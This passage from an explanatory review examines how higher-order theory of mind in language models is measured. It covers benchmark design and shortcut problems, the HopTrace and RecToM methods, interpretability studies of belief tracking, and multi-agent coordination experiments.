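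The models got more than a quarter of the first-order questions wrong, so nesting is not the only difficulty. Accuracy rose slightly at fifth order for two of the models, which may be due to the design of the stories. The event that settles the deepest layer always comes early in the story, so a model that names an early location is more likely to be right.

These scores also depend heavily on how the models answer. With extended thinking, the average was 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. When You and colleagues offered seven options for each question about the narratives, Claude Opus 5.5's score on the certified questions rose from 35.2% to 89.2%, while GPT-6 Sol's stayed at about 55%. Some of that gain may come from eliminating wrong options, but it is large enough to suggest that the open-ended score understated what Claude Opus 5.5 could work out.

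People also found the questions hard. In a pilot study, 20 adults read three of the stories and could not reread them while answering. They correctly answered 58.3% of the certified first-order questions, 6.7% of the fourth-order ones and 11.7% of the fifth-order ones. They scored 41.7% on the fourth-order controls, which allow shortcuts. Their scores are not comparable with the models' scores, because the models had access to the whole text while answering. Treating such a test as a criterion for theory of mind is risky, because adults who clearly have theory of mind would fail it.

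Accuracy improved when a program did part of the task. In HopTrace, a method by You and colleagues, a language model reads the story once and records each event, who observed it, and who knew which others had observed it. An ordinary program then looks up the answer. Like the Theory of Mind Utility, HopTrace derives beliefs from an ordered record of what agents have encountered. The table compares it with three other methods on the narratives, with results averaged over the same four models. TimeToM builds a timeline of beliefs for each character, and RecToM constructs one character's perspective inside another's.

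| Method | First order | Fourth order | Fifth order | All five orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 90.3% | 39.3% | 34.8% | 55.2% |
| TimeToM | 72.5% | 48.3% | 42.5% | 55.3% |
| RecToM | 74.5% | 45.0% | 41.3% | 54.9% |
| HopTrace | 91.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% | 76.6% |

On a subset of 90 questions, the program scored 73.1% with the model's records and 100% when You and colleagues gave it correct ones, so the errors came from reading the story. The 100% is expected because the program applies the same rule that certified the questions.

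### How RecToM can score 100% elsewhere

RecToM's scores on HopToM look odd beside the Hi-ToM scores that its creators, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), report in *Mind the Perspective*. RecToM answered all 400 Hi-ToM questions correctly with both GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, and scored 98.5% with Gemini 3 Flash.

To answer the cake question, RecToM would first list every event and the state of the kitchen after it. It would then build Amy's perspective by keeping what she could observe and assuming that her beliefs persist until she sees or hears something new. Next it would build Ben's perspective from only what Amy's contains, then Carol's from Ben's, and Dan's from Carol's. The answer is the cake's location at the end of Dan's perspective. Lei and colleagues prove that belief defined this way satisfies the KD45 axioms.

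Both results can hold because the benchmarks require different things of a model. Hi-ToM's questions rarely have full effective order, and its task description supplies the rules about who observes what. For example, everyone notices when somebody enters or leaves a room, and only the speaker and the listener hear a private remark. These rules leave a language model little to infer. HopToM includes secret observers and distracted bystanders, so a model must work out from the text who noticed what. RecToM made errors of this kind even in its creators' tests. On FANToM, a benchmark of conversations, it sometimes treated a person who arrived late as having heard everything said earlier.

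This does not explain why RecToM scored only 61% to 80% when You and colleagues ran it on Hi-ToM itself. The choice of model cannot be the whole reason, since both studies used Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 67.5% in the rerun. You and colleagues adapted the prompts and used all 600 questions, while Lei and colleagues selected 400.

The answer key is another possible cause. Hi-ToM contains two copies of every question, with different prompts, and for 138 questions the copies have different official answers. These 138 include 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions. If both copies count, a method that gives the same answer to both copies can score at most 88.5%. HopTrace's best result on Hi-ToM was 87.6%.

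### Is effective order an adequate definition?

Effective order identifies questions that only look difficult, but it does not measure how much reasoning an answer takes. The answer depends only on the event that settles the deepest layer, according to You and colleagues' rule. In the cake story, a reader only needs to find the last time all four people watched the cake together. The three later events increase the effective order, but they are distractions that do not affect the answer.

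A question of full effective order can have the same answer as a much simpler one. Dan thinks the cake is in the fridge, so a respondent who ignores Amy, Ben and Carol will still be right. You and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which affects their results. They call a question shortcut-solvable if its answer matches a shallower layer, the belief of the first or last person named, or the real situation. On certified questions of second order and above, two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, scored 64% and 56% when such a shortcut existed and 10% when none did.

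Removing these shortcuts still leaves others. Suppose that Dan secretly looks through the window at the end of the story and sees the cake on the table. His own belief no longer matches the answer, and the question passes You et al.'s test for resisting shortcuts. But the second-order question of where Amy thinks Dan thinks the cake is still has the same answer, "fridge". To exclude every shortcut, a tester would need a set of stories in which the answers to all the simpler questions vary independently.

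The moved key shows the opposite case. The correct answer to "Where does Ben think Anna thinks he thinks the key is?" is the drawer, although the key is in the jar, Ben believes it is there, and he knows Anna believes it is there too. No shortcut on You and colleagues' list therefore gives the right answer. Yet this third-order question has an effective order of only 2, because the move to the jar settles both outer layers.

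The measure also covers only definite beliefs, so it excludes Anna's 0.9 and the creaking floorboard. And it doesn't test the ability to decide whether to model other minds at all, and how deeply, which Wagner and colleagues argue is the first step in using theory of mind. People have to make this decision themselves in real encounters such as negotiations, but benchmark questions indicate what order of reasoning they require. When Wagner and colleagues asked models to identify that order for questions from Hi-ToM and FANToM, GPT-4o was almost perfect.

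### When a correct answer is evidence of a belief

Even a perfect set of questions would not settle whether a system that answers them has higher-order beliefs. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement about whether these models have theory of mind to the use of two standards. A model has theory of mind by the behavioural standard if it attributes the same mental states as people do, and by the computational standard only if it also reaches those attributions in the same way.

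Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to illustrate the difference between behaviour and the computation behind it. In this test, an animal that touches a mark on its own forehead counts as recognising its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself. Supporters and critics of theory of mind in language models can both be right because, as Hu and colleagues observe, most evidence in favour concerns behaviour, while critics mostly use altered tasks to argue that the underlying computation differs from the human one.

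The computational standard has the same weakness as Cuzzolin's demand that machines use simulation. Psychologists have not settled how people attribute beliefs, and a machine might represent other minds accurately by a different method.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, offer a standard that does not depend on resemblance to people. They ask whether something inside the model does the work of a belief, and give four criteria, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

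- Accuracy: the representation is generally right where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: the represented beliefs fit together logically.
- Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the representation helps determine what the model outputs.

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their criteria for a model's own beliefs about the world, but the criteria extend naturally to beliefs about beliefs. Suppose a model has an internal state that represents "Anna thinks Ben thinks the key is in the drawer". That state should change if Anna sees Ben at the window. It should work the same way in a story about cakes, and altering it should change the model's prediction of what Anna will do.

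Other researchers examine behaviour to see whether models use their predictions about others. *Position* (2024), a paper on theory-of-mind benchmarks, distinguishes literal theory of mind (predicting others correctly) from functional theory of mind (acting well in response to them). In simple matrix games with very simple partners, language models could predict well but play badly, or the reverse. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, a prediction that affects a model's answer but not its move is at best a weak case of belief.

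*ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from conversations in which two language models played characters. Before each remark, a model completed a private sentence such as "I think that he/she feels". The benchmark treats these sentences as the characters' true mental states and tests whether other models can infer them from the conversation. On second-order beliefs, people chose the right option 87.5% of the time and GPT-4o mini 65.2%. The human score suggests that the private sentences fit the conversations well, but it is not evidence that the role-playing models had the beliefs. The prompt asked for a second-order thought, so a model would have produced one whether or not it held the belief.

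### What happens inside the models

Researchers can look for belief-like representations by training a probe, a small separate program that reads information from a model's internal activity. According to *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), probes can extract characters' beliefs, and using them to steer a model's activity changes its answers about false beliefs, which is evidence that the model uses these representations. The evidence that the representations are uniform looks weaker. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models represent an all-knowing reader's view of a story fairly stably, but that their representations of other people's beliefs shift with prompt changes that should not matter.

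Other studies trace how a model produces its answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They found that the model labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance, and stores the labels for the character and the container next to the drink. When asked a question, the model uses these labels to look back and find the right drink.

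In one test, Prakash and colleagues copied a language model's internal reference to the answer from one story into another. The correct answers to the two stories were coffee and tea, but the altered model answered "beer", the drink at the copied position in the new story. So the copied reference identified the answer's position rather than the drink itself. When the text stated that one character could see the other, the model also looked up the observed character's actions and added them to the observer's beliefs.

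Sahin and colleagues asked whether the mechanism language models use to track false beliefs is specific to reasoning about minds. They compared false-belief stories with two tasks that have the same structure. In one, a photograph shows a food truck at a place it has since left. In the other, a Python program either copies a list or gives it a second name, then changes the original list. Only the copy keeps the old values. In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same components detected an outdated belief, an outdated photograph and an outdated copy. Later components then retrieved the answer.

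The tasks were similar enough that adding an activity pattern from one shifted the model's answers in another. On questions about beliefs, the pattern that distinguishes outdated from current photographs had a slightly larger effect than the pattern from belief stories, and the pattern from Python programs had 75% of the belief-story pattern's effect. Transfer from belief stories to Python was weaker. On Python questions, the belief-story pattern had 36% of the Python pattern's effect.

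On the computational standard, relying on a general-purpose mechanism counts against the model. In people, one brain region responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs, which many researchers take as a sign of a specialised mechanism. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria allow a general-purpose mechanism, as long as it represents the right belief and the model uses that representation. Sahin and colleagues also point out that their results do not rule out additional circuits that deal only with beliefs.

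A more serious limit is that both studies cover only first-order beliefs. A signal that separates an old location from a current one is not enough to answer the cake question, which requires distinguishing four candidate locations and four people.

The most direct evidence on nested questions comes from You and colleagues, who prevented Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B from attending to particular paragraphs of a story. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that determines the answer to the full question typically reduced the probability of the model's answer by a factor of more than 100,000. Hiding all the paragraphs that determine the answers to the shallower layers had little effect. When the models answered fourth-order questions incorrectly, 75% of Gemma's answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct for a shallower layer, and these answers usually depended on the paragraph for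 that layer.

The models may therefore identify one event without forming the intermediate beliefs, which would be sensible because the answer depends only on that event. You et al. found no intermediate nested representations but caution that their experiments do not rule them out.

### Adding theory of mind to agents

If explicit reasoning about other minds helps models answer questions, it might also help them work together. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this in a simulated city. Three agents deliver food, medicine and security to three districts from a supply point. Each district consumes some of its stocks every turn and loses health when they run low. The score is the districts' average health after each agent has had up to seven turns.

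Kostka and Chudziak compared four versions of the agents, running each with five models, all from 2024 or earlier. The first version had no extra module. The second had a theory-of-mind section in its prompt, where it wrote down what it expected the other agents to do. The third wrote down its own beliefs about the city, and a logic program checked them for contradictions. The fourth had both modules.

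The modules had no consistent effect. GPT-4o did well in every version, including the one without modules, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as good. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse throughout. Llama 3.1 8B did best with the theory-of-mind module alone and worst without it. More capable models sometimes coordinated better by predicting the other agents correctly, but weaker ones often acted on wrong predictions. The logic checks prevented some errors, but vague statements in ordinary language limited what they could catch.

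This is a weak test of higher-order belief. The theory-of-mind module required predictions of actions and intentions, not of beliefs about beliefs. The agents also had little need to infer one another's plans, because they announced them in messages that all three could read.

Games with opponents make it harder to avoid the problem. In Decrypto, players have to give clues that their teammates will understand but their opponents will not, so they must consider what each side knows. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lupu and colleagues in which language-model agents did worse than both people and simple programs that only compare the meanings of words.
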